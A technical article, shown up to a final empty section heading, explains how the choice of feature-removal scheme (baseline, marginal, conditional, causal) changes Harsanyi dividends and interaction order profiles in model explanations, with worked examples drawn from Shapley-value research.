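# How Harsanyi dividends depend on the way features are removed from a model

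## What a Harsanyi dividend is and where feature removal enters

A Harsanyi dividend is the part of a group's joint result that remains after subtracting everything its smaller subgroups account for. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who produce something together might divide it, and researchers usually credit it to Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. In machine learning, the players are a model's inputs. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of image patches that together form a head. The dividend of that set of patches is what their combination adds to the classifier's output beyond what the single patches and smaller groups add.

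People compute dividends to learn how a model combines its inputs. If the dividends of single inputs are large and the rest are small, the model behaves much like a sum of separate effects. If most of the weight is on large groups of inputs, the model can't be described that simply. It is hard to tell whether deep networks are like this, because computing a dividend takes more than the model itself. The calculation needs the model's outputs with some inputs missing, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose what to feed in instead.

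### The value function

Let f be a trained model with n features, and let x be the instance, the input whose prediction we want to explain. The output f(x) is a single number, such as a predicted price or the score of one class. To divide this number among groups of features, we need to know what the model would output if it had only some of them. The value function v assigns to each subset S of the features the output v(S) at x when only the features in S are present. There are 2^n such subsets, from the empty set ∅ to the full set D, and v(D) = f(x).

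Only the last of these numbers comes from the model alone. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes how to get the others by extending f to a function of x and S that agrees with f when every feature is present and ignores the values of absent features. The paper surveys 25 explanation methods, which use thirteen different ways to do this. Two of the thirteen don't fully ignore the absent values. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a prediction, replaces a discrete feature in tabular data with a random draw from every value except the original, so the original value still affects the result.

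### From values to dividends

The dividend of the empty set is v(∅). The dividend of any larger set S is v(S) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Unrolling this recursion gives an alternating sum, in which |S| is the number of features in S:

m(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

In the other direction, the dividends add back up to the values:

v(T) = sum over all S ⊆ T of m(S)

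The dividends are the only numbers with this second property, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues recall in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2025). Mathematicians call them the Möbius transform of v.

Suppose a model predicts the nightly price of a hotel room from two features, a sea view (1) and a balcony (2), and the room has both. Let v(∅) = 100, v({1}) = 140, v({2}) = 130 and v({1,2}) = 250. Then m(∅) = 100, m({1}) = 140 − 100 = 40, m({2}) = 130 − 100 = 30 and m({1,2}) = 250 − 140 − 130 + 100 = 80. The four dividends sum to v({1,2}) = 250, and the pair's dividend is more than half of the 150 that the two features add.

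If a different convention for the missing balcony raises v({1}) from 140 to 200 and leaves the other three values unchanged, the view's own dividend becomes 100 and the pair's dividend drops to 20, even though the model and the room are the same. The Shapley value gives each feature an equal share, m(S)/|S|, of every dividend whose set S contains it. This and related rules only divide up dividends that v has already fixed, so the removal method must be chosen before they are applied.

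Dividends can be negative. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. Although the word "but" had a negative dividend by itself, its Shapley value was positive because it also belongs to groups with positive dividends. Its interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strongly positive, which fits the way "but" reverses a complaint.

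### Four removal schemes

A removal scheme is the rule for what the model gets in place of the absent features. Write x_S for the values of the present features and R for the set of absent ones. X stands for a random row of the data. Four schemes matter most here:

- Baseline removal sets the absent features to fixed reference values b: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).
- Marginal removal draws them jointly from the data, ignoring the values of the present ones, and averages: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
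- Conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the present ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Causal removal sets the present features by intervention in a causal model of the world and lets the absent ones respond: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the last formula, and one of its examples shows how the four removal methods differ. A model predicts bike rentals from season and temperature, and the season influences the temperature. For a winter day at 13 degrees Celsius, with the season present and the temperature absent, baseline removal uses one reference temperature, perhaps the yearly mean. Marginal removal draws temperatures from the whole year, so some of its runs pair winter with July heat. This is an off-distribution input, a masked input unlike anything in the model's training data. Conditional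 removal draws only from winter days. Causal removal does the same here, because winter causes winter temperatures.

When the temperature is present and the season is absent, conditional removal draws the season from days at about 13 degrees, while causal removal draws it from the whole year because heating the air would not change the season.

Causal removal therefore needs a causal graph, which the data do not supply. Heskes and colleagues built four causal models with the same joint distribution of two features, and their causal Shapley values differed from one graph to another. (Many papers use "interventional" for marginal removal, a confusing habit with a reason behind it.)

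For some models and data, the choice of removal method makes very little difference. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that on a linear model, marginal removal gives the same values as baseline removal with b set to the feature means. When the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal coincide, and if the model is also multilinear (linear in each feature while the others stay fixed), both match the baseline at the means. A deep network on natural data generally meets neither condition, because neighbouring pixels and words depend on each other and the network is far from linear.

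### Order and the order profile

The order of a dividend is the number of features in its set. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) uses "order" differently, to mean the context size, which is the number of other features present when one measures the interaction of a single pair.

An order profile describes a whole prediction by adding up the dividends at each order. In the absolute order profile, the entry for order k is the sum of |m(S)| over all sets of k features, divided by the sum of |m(S)| over all non-empty sets. In the signed profile, the entry is the sum of m(S) over all sets of k features, divided by f(x) − v(∅), which equals the sum of m(S) over all non-empty sets.

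The absolute and signed measures can disagree badly. Suppose one single feature has a dividend of +1, two pairs have dividends of +5 and −4, and all other non-empty sets have dividends of zero. In absolute terms, the pairs account for 9 of 10 units, or 90%. In signed terms, they contribute 5 − 4 = 1 out of a total of 2, or 50%. If the second pair's dividend were −5, the signed profile would show no second-order contribution.

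Because of this cancellation, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (2020) proposes summing absolute values to measure how much interaction is present. *HyperSHAP* (2025), a study of how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance, likewise sorts absolute dividends by the size of their sets. The signed profile shows how much of the prediction each order accounts for after cancellation, but it is undefined when f(x) equals v(∅), and its shares can exceed 100% or be negative.

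In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) reduce the absolute profile to one number, the average order weighted by absolute strength. In the example above, it is (1·1 + 2·9)/10 = 1.9. They computed it for several standard classifiers on four tabular data sets, using marginal removal. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point by looking up similar training points, had a very high average order but tended to be less accurate than an additive model with no interactions. A high average order therefore does not show that a model has learned something sophisticated, and they add that it does not necessarily make a model hard to explain.

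### Removal schemes and decompositions of the model

So far the dividends have been numbers computed for one instance. When the instance varies, each dividend becomes a function of the features in its set, and these functions add up to f. Writing f as a sum of components f_S, one for each set S and each depending only on the features in S, is called a functional decomposition of f. Every f has many such decompositions. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give the example of x1 + x2·x3, which can also be written as 2·x1 plus the three-feature component x2·x3 − x1. The highest-order component has two features in the first sum and three in the second.

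Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a statistical method that splits a function into a constant, main effects of single features, and interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues constructed such a decomposition for each of baseline, marginal and conditional removal. For every feature set S, they average the model over the features outside S, then subtract all the lower-order components. They also define a local game whose value function is the same set of averages evaluated at the instance x. The dividends of this game equal the functional ANOVA effects at x, because the same subtraction produces both.

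Bordt and von Luxburg showed that every subset-compliant value function yields a decomposition of f whose components are the dividends. A value function v is subset-compliant if v(D) = f(x) and v(S) depends only on the coordinates of x in S. All four schemes above qualify. Conversely, any decomposition comes from such a value function. If v(S) is defined as the sum of the components whose sets lie inside S, the dividends of v are the original components. Gevaert and Saeys reached the same conclusion using removal operators, which turn f into a function that no longer depends on the removed features and leave f unchanged when nothing is removed. They proved that every additive decomposition comes from some family of such operators.

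The choice of removal scheme therefore determines the decomposition, and the formal conditions rule out very few schemes. For example, a scheme that outputs 0 whenever any feature is missing is subset-compliant. Under it, the dividend of every non-empty set except the full set is zero, so any model, even a plain sum, appears as a single interaction of order n. Nobody would recommend this scheme, but rejecting it requires a reason beyond the formal conditions.

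Gevaert and Saeys showed that each function f has a unique minimal dependency structure, the smallest collection of sets of features from which one can build it. This structure depends only on f. For x1 + x2·x3, it consists of {1} and {2,3}. It identifies the interactions that no decomposition can avoid, but it does not give their size, which an order profile measures.

One can also choose the decomposition first and derive the removal scheme from it. When features are independent, the dividends under conditional removal are the classical functional ANOVA components, and components of different sets are uncorrelated. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that conditional expectations no longer isolate pure interactions when features are dependent. They instead require each component to be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its features.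 This condition determines a unique decomposition, whose components at x are the dividends of the corresponding value function. In their experiments on tabular data, first- and second-order components often captured most of the variance in the model's output. This is partly due to the criterion, which they say generally assigns less variance to higher orders. Their theorem assumes continuous features with a joint density that is positive everywhere, so it does not cover features that are exact copies of one another.

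### A running example

Copied features are a good test of the removal schemes, and we use one small model throughout. Let f(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2·x3, where each feature is a bit (0 or 1), and let the instance be (1,1,1), so f(x) = 1. We consider two versions of the data. In the first, the three features are independent fair bits, so all eight rows are equally likely. In the second, they are three copies of one fair bit, so only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) occur, each half the time. Each feature equals 1 half the time in both versions.

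By Gevaert and Saeys's criterion, every decomposition of the product f must include an interaction of all three features, whatever the data. But on the copied bits, f equals the one-feature function x1 on every row that occurs, and the two differ only on inputs outside the distribution, such as (1,1,0).

The features play the same role in f, so under any scheme that treats them alike v(S) depends only on how many features are present. (Causal removal may not treat them alike, if one bit is the original and the other two are copied from it.) Write v0, v1 and v2 for the values with none, one and two present; with all three present the value is 1. The dividends are then:

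- order 1, three sets: v1 − v0 each
- order 2, three sets: v2 − 2·v1 + v0 each
- order 3, one set: 1 − 3·v2 + 3·v1 − v0

The removal scheme has to supply v0, v1 and v2.

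## Replacing absent features with fixed baseline values

Baseline removal supplies v0, v1 and v2 with one run of the model each. Let all three bits share one reference value b. Present bits equal 1 and the model multiplies its inputs, so v0 = b³, v1 = b² and v2 = b. Three choices of b give these dividends:

| b | v0, v1, v2 | Each single bit | Each pair | All three bits | Profile over orders 1, 2, 3 |
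|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| 1/2 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the same model and instance, the output is attributed entirely to the three-way interaction when b = 0, but mostly to single features and pairs when b = 1/2. When b = 1, removing a bit changes nothing, so the empty set's dividend equals the whole output. All other dividends are zero, which leaves the order profile undefined. Once b is fixed, the dividends don't depend on the data, so the table is the same for the independent bits and the copied bits.

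No bit ever equals 1/2, although that value may look neutral because it is the mean of each bit in both versions of the data. The function min(x1, x2, x3), the smallest input, agrees with the product on all eight rows of bits. With b = 1/2 it gives v0 = v1 = v2 = 1/2, and its only non-zero dividend on a non-empty set is 1/2, on all three bits. The product therefore has 14% of its dividend strength at order 3 and the minimum has 100%, even though they agree on every possible row. A network trained on bits could follow either function between 0 and 1, and its training data would not determine which.

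### The dividends of a product

The table is one case of a general formula. Let f be a product of n factors:

f(x) = w · (x_1 − d_1) · (x_2 − d_2) · … · (x_n − d_n)

Here w is a constant and d_j is the value of feature j that makes the whole product zero. Each factor splits in two at the baseline:

x_j − d_j = (x_j − b_j) + (b_j − d_j)

Multiplying out gives 2^n terms, one for each set S of features that contribute their first part:

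m(S) = w · [product of (x_j − b_j) over j in S] · [product of (b_j − d_j) over j outside S]

Masking a feature j sets its value to b_j, so x_j − b_j becomes zero. Every term whose set contains j disappears, and the other terms don't change. The value v(T) is therefore the sum of the terms whose sets lie inside T. Only the dividends have that property, so these terms are the dividends.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2021) give a two-feature example in *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values*, a paper they later renamed *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*. The function is w·(x1 − 2)·(x2 − 3), and the instance is (3, 4), where the output is w. With both baselines at 1, the formula gives:

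- m(∅) = w · (1 − 2) · (1 − 3) = 2w
- m({1}) = w · (3 − 1) · (1 − 3) = −4w
- m({2}) = w · (4 − 1) · (1 − 2) = −3w
- m({1,2}) = w · (3 − 1) · (4 − 1) = 6w

The dividends add up to w, as they must. With baselines of 2 and 3, the only nonzero dividend is the pair's, which is w. The Shapley values change too. Under the baselines (2, 3), each feature gets w/2, while under (1, 1) the first gets −4w + 3w = −w and the second gets −3w + 3w = 0.

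### "Correct" and "incorrect" baselines

For a product like this, Ren and colleagues call d_j the correct baseline of feature j, because setting any one feature to its d_j makes the whole product zero. If q of the n baselines are incorrect, the function appears to contain at most 2^q interactions (their Theorem 3). The orders of these interactions run from n − q to n, and the number at order k is the binomial coefficient "q choose k − (n − q)" (Theorem 4).

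Both results follow from the product formula. If feature j has its correct baseline, b_j − d_j is zero, so any set that leaves j out has a dividend of zero. A set with a nonzero dividend must therefore contain all n − q features with correct baselines, and it may contain any of the other q, which gives 2^q possible sets. This count includes the empty set when all n baselines are incorrect, and it falls if some x_j equals b_j. The proof also shows that all 2^q dividends have the same size when each incorrect baseline lies halfway between d_j and x_j.

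A worked example from Ren and colleagues shows how much a single baseline can change the dividends. The function is −4.23·x1·x2·x4·x5·x6·(x7 − 0.63)·x8, and every feature equals 1. With the correct baselines, there is one dividend of −1.565, and each of the seven features gets a Shapley value of −0.2236. Setting all baselines to zero is incorrect only for feature 7, but it produces two dividends, −4.23 for the full set of seven and +2.665 for the set of six without feature 7. Dividing each dividend equally among the features in its set gives −0.6043 for feature 7 and −0.1601 for each of the others, which are the Shapley values that Ren and colleagues report. Order 6 now holds 39% of the total absolute dividend strength, all of which was at order 7 with the correct baselines.

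Calling a baseline "correct" assumes that the product form is the right description of the function. Ren and colleagues raise this issue with the example 3.2·x1·x2 + 1.5·x3·(x4 − 1). Written this way, the function has two interactions, and the correct baseline for x4 is 1. Multiplied out, it is 3.2·x1·x2 + 1.5·x3·x4 − 1.5·x3, which has three terms and suggests a baseline of 0. They choose the first form by Occam's razor, preferring the description with the fewest interactions. That convention is reasonable, but both forms give the same outputs, so the function itself does not determine which one is right.

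A variable may also have no correct baseline. In x1·x2 + (x1 − 1)·x3, the first product needs a baseline of 0 for x1 and the second needs a baseline of 1. At the instance (2, 1, 1), with baselines of 0 for x2 and x3, setting the baseline of x1 to 0 gives dividends of 2 for {1,2}, 2 for {1,3} and −1 for {3}. Setting it to 1 gives dividends of 1 for {1,2}, 1 for {1,3} and 1 for {2}. Each choice keeps one product whole and splits the other, and any other baseline for x1 splits both. Ren and colleagues met this problem in a set of published test functions with 92 input variables. They could assign correct baselines to only 61, leaving out variables that belonged to conflicting interactions and those that interacted with nothing. A deep network surely uses each input in many ways at once, so such conflicts should be common there.

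### How the baseline moves the order profile

It helps to measure each baseline on a scale where d_j is 0 and x_j is 1. On that scale the baseline is r_j = (b_j − d_j)/(x_j − d_j), and the product formula becomes:

m(S) = f(x) · [product of (1 − r_j) over j in S] · [product of r_j over j outside S]

So every product with a non-zero output behaves like x1·x2·…·xn at the instance (1, 1, …, 1), and we can study that case alone. Give all features the same baseline b, between 0 and 1. A set of k features then has the dividend (1 − b)^k · b^(n−k), and the dividends of order k sum to

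"n choose k" · (1 − b)^k · b^(n−k).

This is the binomial distribution for the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − b, so the mean order is n(1 − b). This mean includes the empty set, which has order 0. Over non-empty sets alone, as in the order profile, the mean is n(1 − b)/(1 − b^n).

With ten features and b = 0, all the strength is at order 10. With b = 1/2, the mean order is 5 and the full set holds only 1/1,023 of the strength. With b = 0.9, single features hold 59% of the strength. Since all the dividends are positive, the signed and absolute profiles agree, and neither shows that the baseline is responsible for these differences.

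When b is below 0 or above 1, the dividends have mixed signs. At b = −1, a set of k features has a dividend of size 2^k, with a sign that alternates with k. The absolute values add up to (2 + 1)^n = 3^n, while the dividends still add up to (2 − 1)^n = 1. For ten features, the absolute values total 59,049 and the output is 1. The signs are mixed whenever the value that makes a factor zero lies between the baseline and the instance. This was true of the two-feature example above, with r = −1 and r = −2, where the dividends have a total size of 15|w| and the output is w.

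Ren and colleagues compared baselines on the product of five features at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), using the same absolute profile as here. For the baselines they tried, the formula gives:

| Baselines of the five features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 16% | 32% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 51% | 26% |
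| 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 2% | 16% | 39% | 34% | 9% |

They conclude that incorrect baselines make a high-order function look like a mixture of low and high orders.

Functions that are not products can have several non-zero dividends even with the correct baseline. Another of their test functions is sigmoid(5·x1·x2·x3 + 5·x4 − 7.5), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The instance is all ones, and they regard 0 as the correct baseline for every feature. Computing the sixteen values with this baseline gives three non-zero dividends on non-empty sets: 0.77 on all four features, and about 0.08 each on {1,2,3} and {4}. With a baseline of 1/2 for every feature, the dividend of the full set changes sign, to −0.37, and order 3 holds more strength than any other order.

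### What a change of baseline cannot do

Mathematicians use the same decomposition to approximate functions of many variables. They call the baseline the anchor and the decomposition the anchored decomposition. It goes back at least to Sobol' (1969), according to *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). Rieger and Wendland (2024) set out its properties in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*. Their formula for the components is the alternating sum that defines a dividend. Each component is zero whenever any of its features equals its anchor value, and no other decomposition of f has this property.

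People describe a baseline dividend as an AND because the effect of a set is present only when every feature in the set differs from its baseline. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) points out that if a decomposition averages over features instead of fixing them, its components need not vanish when one participating feature is set to zero, so what looks like a main effect can include part of an interaction.

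Rieger and Wendland also state that if f can be written as a sum of components, none of which involves all the features of some set V, then the anchored decomposition has no component on V or any larger set, whatever the anchor. For any such set S, each component in the original sum ignores some feature j of S. In the alternating sum for m(S), we can pair each subset T that lacks j with T plus j. The component takes the same value on both, with opposite signs, so each pair cancels and the component contributes nothing to m(S). Since this holds for every component, m(S) is zero.

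A change of baseline can therefore move strength from a set down to its subsets, but it cannot raise the highest order of interaction in f. Under every baseline, an additive model has only first-order dividends, and a sum of pairwise functions has no third-order ones. So a non-zero baseline dividend on ten features of a deep network is evidence, up to rounding error, of a real ten-way dependence in f rather than an artifact of the baseline.

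That dependence may lie in a part of the input space that never occurs in the data. On the copied bits, the product and x1 agree on every row that occurs, yet with b = 0 the product has one dividend of order 3 and x1 has one of order 1. The third-order interaction belongs to the product, but it describes the product's values on rows that cannot occur.

People also choose baselines for opposite purposes. Engineers who want a fast substitute for a slow simulation need a baseline, or anchor, that lets them keep only the low-order terms. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) notes that the decomposition is exact for any anchor, but a well-chosen one gives an accurate approximation with few terms, and it uses the mean of the inputs. Ren and colleagues want the baseline that shows the fewest interactions, and look for it by penalising low-order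 effects, a method that a later section returns to. For a product of bits, the engineers' baseline would spread the strength over low and middle orders, while Ren and colleagues' baseline would put it all at the highest order.

### Features that can stand in for one another

Baseline dividends represent an AND compactly but need many interactions to represent an OR. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its n features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the instance where all features are 1, with a baseline of 0, v(∅) = 0 and v(S) = 1 for every non-empty set S. Each single feature has a dividend of 1. Each pair has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. Each triple has 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1. In general, m(S) is 1 for sets of odd size and −1 for non-empty sets of even size, so every non-empty set has a dividend with absolute value 1. With ten features,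 this simple rule produces 1,023 interactions with a mean order of about 5.

If we swap the roles of the two states, so that 0 counts as present and 1 as masked, the new value of a set T is the old value of the set of features outside T. This value is 0 for the full set and 1 for every other set. Only one non-empty set now has a non-zero dividend, compared with 1,023 before. It is the set of all n features, and its dividend is −1 because the output drops only if every feature is 0.

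In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use this swap to define a separate OR interaction. They prove that it equals, up to sign, an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged. It also equals, up to sign, the co-Möbius transform in Fumagalli and colleagues, which measures the interaction of a set while all other features are present, whereas an ordinary dividend measures it while they are all absent.

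The swap shortens the explanation but does not lower its order. For the OR of ten features, the mean order rises from about 5 to exactly 10. The running example changes in the opposite direction. If we explain the product of three bits at (0, 0, 0) with a baseline of 1, the single third-order term becomes seven dividends of size 1, with 43% of their total size at order 1, 43% at order 2 and 14% at order 3.

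Cheng and colleagues use AND and OR interactions together. They divide the network's output for each masked input into an AND part and an OR part, and learn the division that leaves the fewest interactions. The division has one free number for each of the 2^n masked inputs. This method can give compact descriptions. In image classifiers, they found on average about 22 interactions with a noticeable effect per image for handwritten digits and about 46 for small colour photographs. But the resulting order profile depends on the learned division as well as on the baseline, so it is not comparable with a profile of plain dividends.

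### The link to Taylor expansion

The Taylor expansion of a smooth function f around the baseline b is a sum of terms. Each term is a product of powers of the differences x_j − b_j, multiplied by a constant that comes from the derivatives of f at b. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove that the dividend of a set S is the sum of all terms that involve every feature in S and no others. This follows by the same argument as for products, because masking feature j makes x_j − b_j zero and removes every term that contains it. Fumagalli and colleagues restate the result for functional ANOVA in their Theorem 1, which says that the components under baseline removal are these sums wherever f equals its Taylor series around b.

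The order of a dividend is the number of features it involves, which can differ from the degree of the Taylor terms it contains. Deng and colleagues give the example of a face detector with a term that multiplies the square of the eye difference by the nose and mouth differences. This term has degree 4 but involves three features, so it belongs to a dividend of order 3. A strongly curved function of one feature has Taylor terms of every degree but only a first-order dividend.

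As the baseline approaches the instance, higher-order dividends typically shrink faster than lower-order ones, because a term in the expansion that involves k features contains at least k small differences multiplied together. Halving all the differences shrinks a typical first-order dividend by a factor of 2, a second-order one by 4 and a tenth-order one by about 1,000. For almost any smooth model, a baseline close enough to the instance therefore makes the profile nearly all first-order. This is consistent with the binomial formula, in which the mean order over non-empty sets approaches 1 as b approaches 1.

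An experiment that Deng and colleagues ran for another purpose is consistent with this. They trained a small network with sigmoid units on handwritten digits and placed the baseline near each image by adding random noise to it. When they dropped every Taylor term above degree 2, the Shapley values computed from the remaining terms differed from the actual ones by 1.18% on average. A smooth network is almost linear near any image, so this small difference does not show that the network has almost no high-order interactions.

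Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. This creates a sharp corner at zero, and Deng and colleagues note that the Taylor expansion does not apply to such networks, though a smooth approximation can give some insight. For example, consider the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the instance (1, 1) with baseline b = 0. It outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the pair has a dividend of 1. But the unit is flat around the baseline, so all its derivatives there are zero and the Taylor series contains no interaction. The dividend is still well defined because it is computed only from outputs at the masked inputs, without derivatives.

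### Baselines in common use

In practice nobody knows the d_j of a deep network, if it has any, so people use conventional baselines. The most common for images are zero and each pixel's mean over the data. Ren and colleagues point out that the two are the same when the images have been normalised to a mean of zero. They object that both add information, because masked pixels show up as black or grey dots, which the network may treat as part of the picture. A third convention replaces each masked pixel with its value in a blurred copy of the image, so the baseline depends on the image. In smooth areas such as a clear sky, the blurred value is almost the same as the original. The argument from the Taylor expansion suggests that blurring would give lower orders than a black baseline on the same network.

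Text has no natural zero or average word. Cheng and colleagues replace absent words with a mask token, a placeholder that some language models learn to fill in during training. For images, they use the pixel mean. They acknowledge that such baselines can bias the results. A mask token at least avoids inserting a word with its own meaning. But a sentence with most of its words masked may still be unlike the model's training data, even if the model has often seen a few masked words at a time.

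Under all of these conventions, if x_i already equals b_i, masking feature i changes nothing, so v(S) is the same with and without i for every S. The terms of the alternating sum then cancel in pairs, and every dividend of a set containing i is zero. Ren and colleagues include a proof, and the case b = 1 in the running example is the extreme form of this effect. With a black baseline, the black pixels of an image can't appear in any interaction, even though a network may well recognise a handwritten 1 partly by the empty space on either side of the stroke. With a mean baseline, a loan applicant of exactly average age gets no dividend for age, however much the model relies on it.

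This also limits the order profile, because no nonzero dividend can have a higher order than the number of features that differ from their baselines. With a black baseline, two images can have different profiles under the same network simply because one contains more black. Averaging the dividends over many baselines reduces this effect, since a feature rarely equals all of its baseline values.

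## Averaging over data, and the two meanings of interventional

Marginal removal takes its baselines from a data set instead of using a single fixed one. Each run of the model still uses one baseline, a real row of the data, so much of what holds for fixed baselines also holds here.

### The averaging theorem

Take one row b of the background data. Write v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_R) for the value function that uses b as the baseline, and m_b(S) for its dividends. The marginal value v(S) is the average of v_b(S) over all rows. A dividend is a sum of values with fixed plus and minus signs, and we can average such a sum term by term:

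m(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · [average over b of v_b(T)]

= average over b of [sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_b(T)]

= average over b of m_b(S)

The marginal dividend of a set is therefore the average of its baseline dividends over the data. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, derive the same result for Shapley values. Their result also follows from the one for dividends, because a Shapley value is a sum of fixed fractions of dividends.

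The proof requires only that the distribution of rows be the same for every set T. Some methods draw each absent feature separately from its own column of the data, which amounts to averaging over artificial rows with independent features. The theorem still holds, but the dividends can be different.

Computing exact marginal dividends takes many runs of the model, because the value of each feature set is an average over background rows. With 16 features there are 65,536 sets, so 100 background rows require about 6.5 million runs for one prediction. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) stored precomputed values for test problems of up to 16 features in *shapiq*, a Python package that computes dividends under marginal or conditional removal, so that other researchers need not repeat the runs.

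### Strength cannot rise, but the share of high orders can

The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so |m(S)| is at most the average of |m_b(S)| over the rows. Summing over all sets of k features shows that the total absolute strength at order k under marginal removal is at most the average of the totals under the separate baselines. These two quantities are equal if no set of k features has a positive dividend under one row and a negative one under another.

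This limits the strength at each order but not each order's share of the total. Let f = x1 + x2·x3 and let the instance be (0, 1, 1). Suppose the data contain only the rows (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), equally often. With the first row as baseline, feature 1 has a dividend of −1 and the pair {2,3} has a dividend of 1. With the second row, both dividends are 1. Averaging over the two baselines cancels the dividends of feature 1 and leaves the pair's dividend at 1, so the share of order 2 rises from 50% to 100%.

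In the running example, f = x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), nothing cancels and the profile depends only on the data. For a row b, let Z be the set of positions where b is zero. The model outputs 1 on the masked input if S includes all of Z, and 0 otherwise. So the only non-zero dividend under this baseline is a 1 on Z itself. By the averaging theorem, m(S) is the fraction of rows whose zeros are exactly the features in S.

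For independent bits, all eight patterns of zeros are equally common, so every subset gets 1/8, including the empty set. The order profile is 43%, 43% and 14%. For copied bits, half the rows are (0,0,0), which puts 1/2 on the full set, and half are (1,1,1), which puts 1/2 on the empty set. Single bits and pairs get 0, so the profile is 0%, 0% and 100%.

The difference is larger with ten bits. If we change only the dependence between the features, from independent bits to copies, the full set's share of the strength rises from 1/1,023 to 1.

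### Additive models and products

In an additive model, the dividend of any set of two or more features is zero under every baseline. Averaging over baselines keeps it zero, so the model has no marginal interactions, however strongly its features depend on each other. If f is a constant plus a sum of functions g_i(x_i), the marginal dividend of feature i is g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i over the data. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal Shapley values likewise recover the separate functions of an additive model even when the features are "arbitrarily dependent". Conditional removal does not have this property.

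The same argument shows that marginal removal, like a fixed baseline, cannot create interactions of a higher order than those in f, so a non-zero marginal dividend is again evidence of a real joint dependence. A marginal dividend of zero is weaker evidence that there is no such dependence, because positive and negative baseline dividends may have cancelled. Averaging also doesn't fix one problem with the mean baseline, which is that in a linear model an applicant of exactly average age gets no dividend for age.

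The simplest model with an interaction is f = x1·x2. Write μ1 and μ2 for the means of the features and cov for their covariance, which measures how far they move together. The four marginal values are:

- v(∅) = E[X1·X2] = μ1·μ2 + cov
- v({1}) = x1·μ2
- v({2}) = μ1·x2
- v({1,2}) = x1·x2

The pair's dividend is therefore x1·x2 − x1·μ2 − μ1·x2 + μ1·μ2 + cov, or

m({1,2}) = (x1 − μ1)·(x2 − μ2) + cov.

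Fumagalli and colleagues derive this for normally distributed features, but the algebra works for any distribution in which these averages exist. The covariance enters through v(∅), the only value where both features are absent and their replacements come from the same row. When only one feature is absent, marginal removal does not account for its dependence on the other. The covariance also appears in the single-feature dividends with the opposite sign: m({1}) = μ2·(x1 − μ1) − cov, and likewise for feature 2. If we drew the two features from separate rows, the covariance would disappear from all of these formulas.

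Dependence in the data can shift the order profile toward higher or lower orders. Suppose two fair bits agree with probability (1 + ε)/2, so that they are independent at ε = 0 and always equal at ε = 1. Their covariance is ε/4. For the product of the bits at (1, 1), the pair's dividend is (1 + ε)/4 and each single-feature dividend is (1 − ε)/4. As ε goes from 0 to 1, the pair's share of the strength rises from 33% to 100%.

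On the same data, Heskes and colleagues also use an exclusive-or model, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The values they give for the instance (0, 0) imply a dividend of −(1 + ε)/2 for the pair and ε/2 for each single bit. The pair's share falls from 100% to 50% as ε rises from 0 to 1.

Theorem 2 of Fumagalli and colleagues equates marginal removal with the mean baseline. The covariance term also explains why the theorem requires independent features for a multilinear model but not for a linear one. The mean of a product of features equals the product of their means when the features are independent, but may not when they are dependent. The independent bits therefore reproduce the dividends of the baseline 1/2, while the copied bits do not.

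Outside these cases, the two removal methods can give sharply different results even for independent features. The baseline 1/2 gave the minimum and the product of three bits very different profiles. Marginal removal gives both functions the same dividends because it evaluates them only on bits, where they are equal. The dividends therefore no longer depend on a model's behaviour at 1/2, which no training row could have shaped.

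### The objection about impossible inputs

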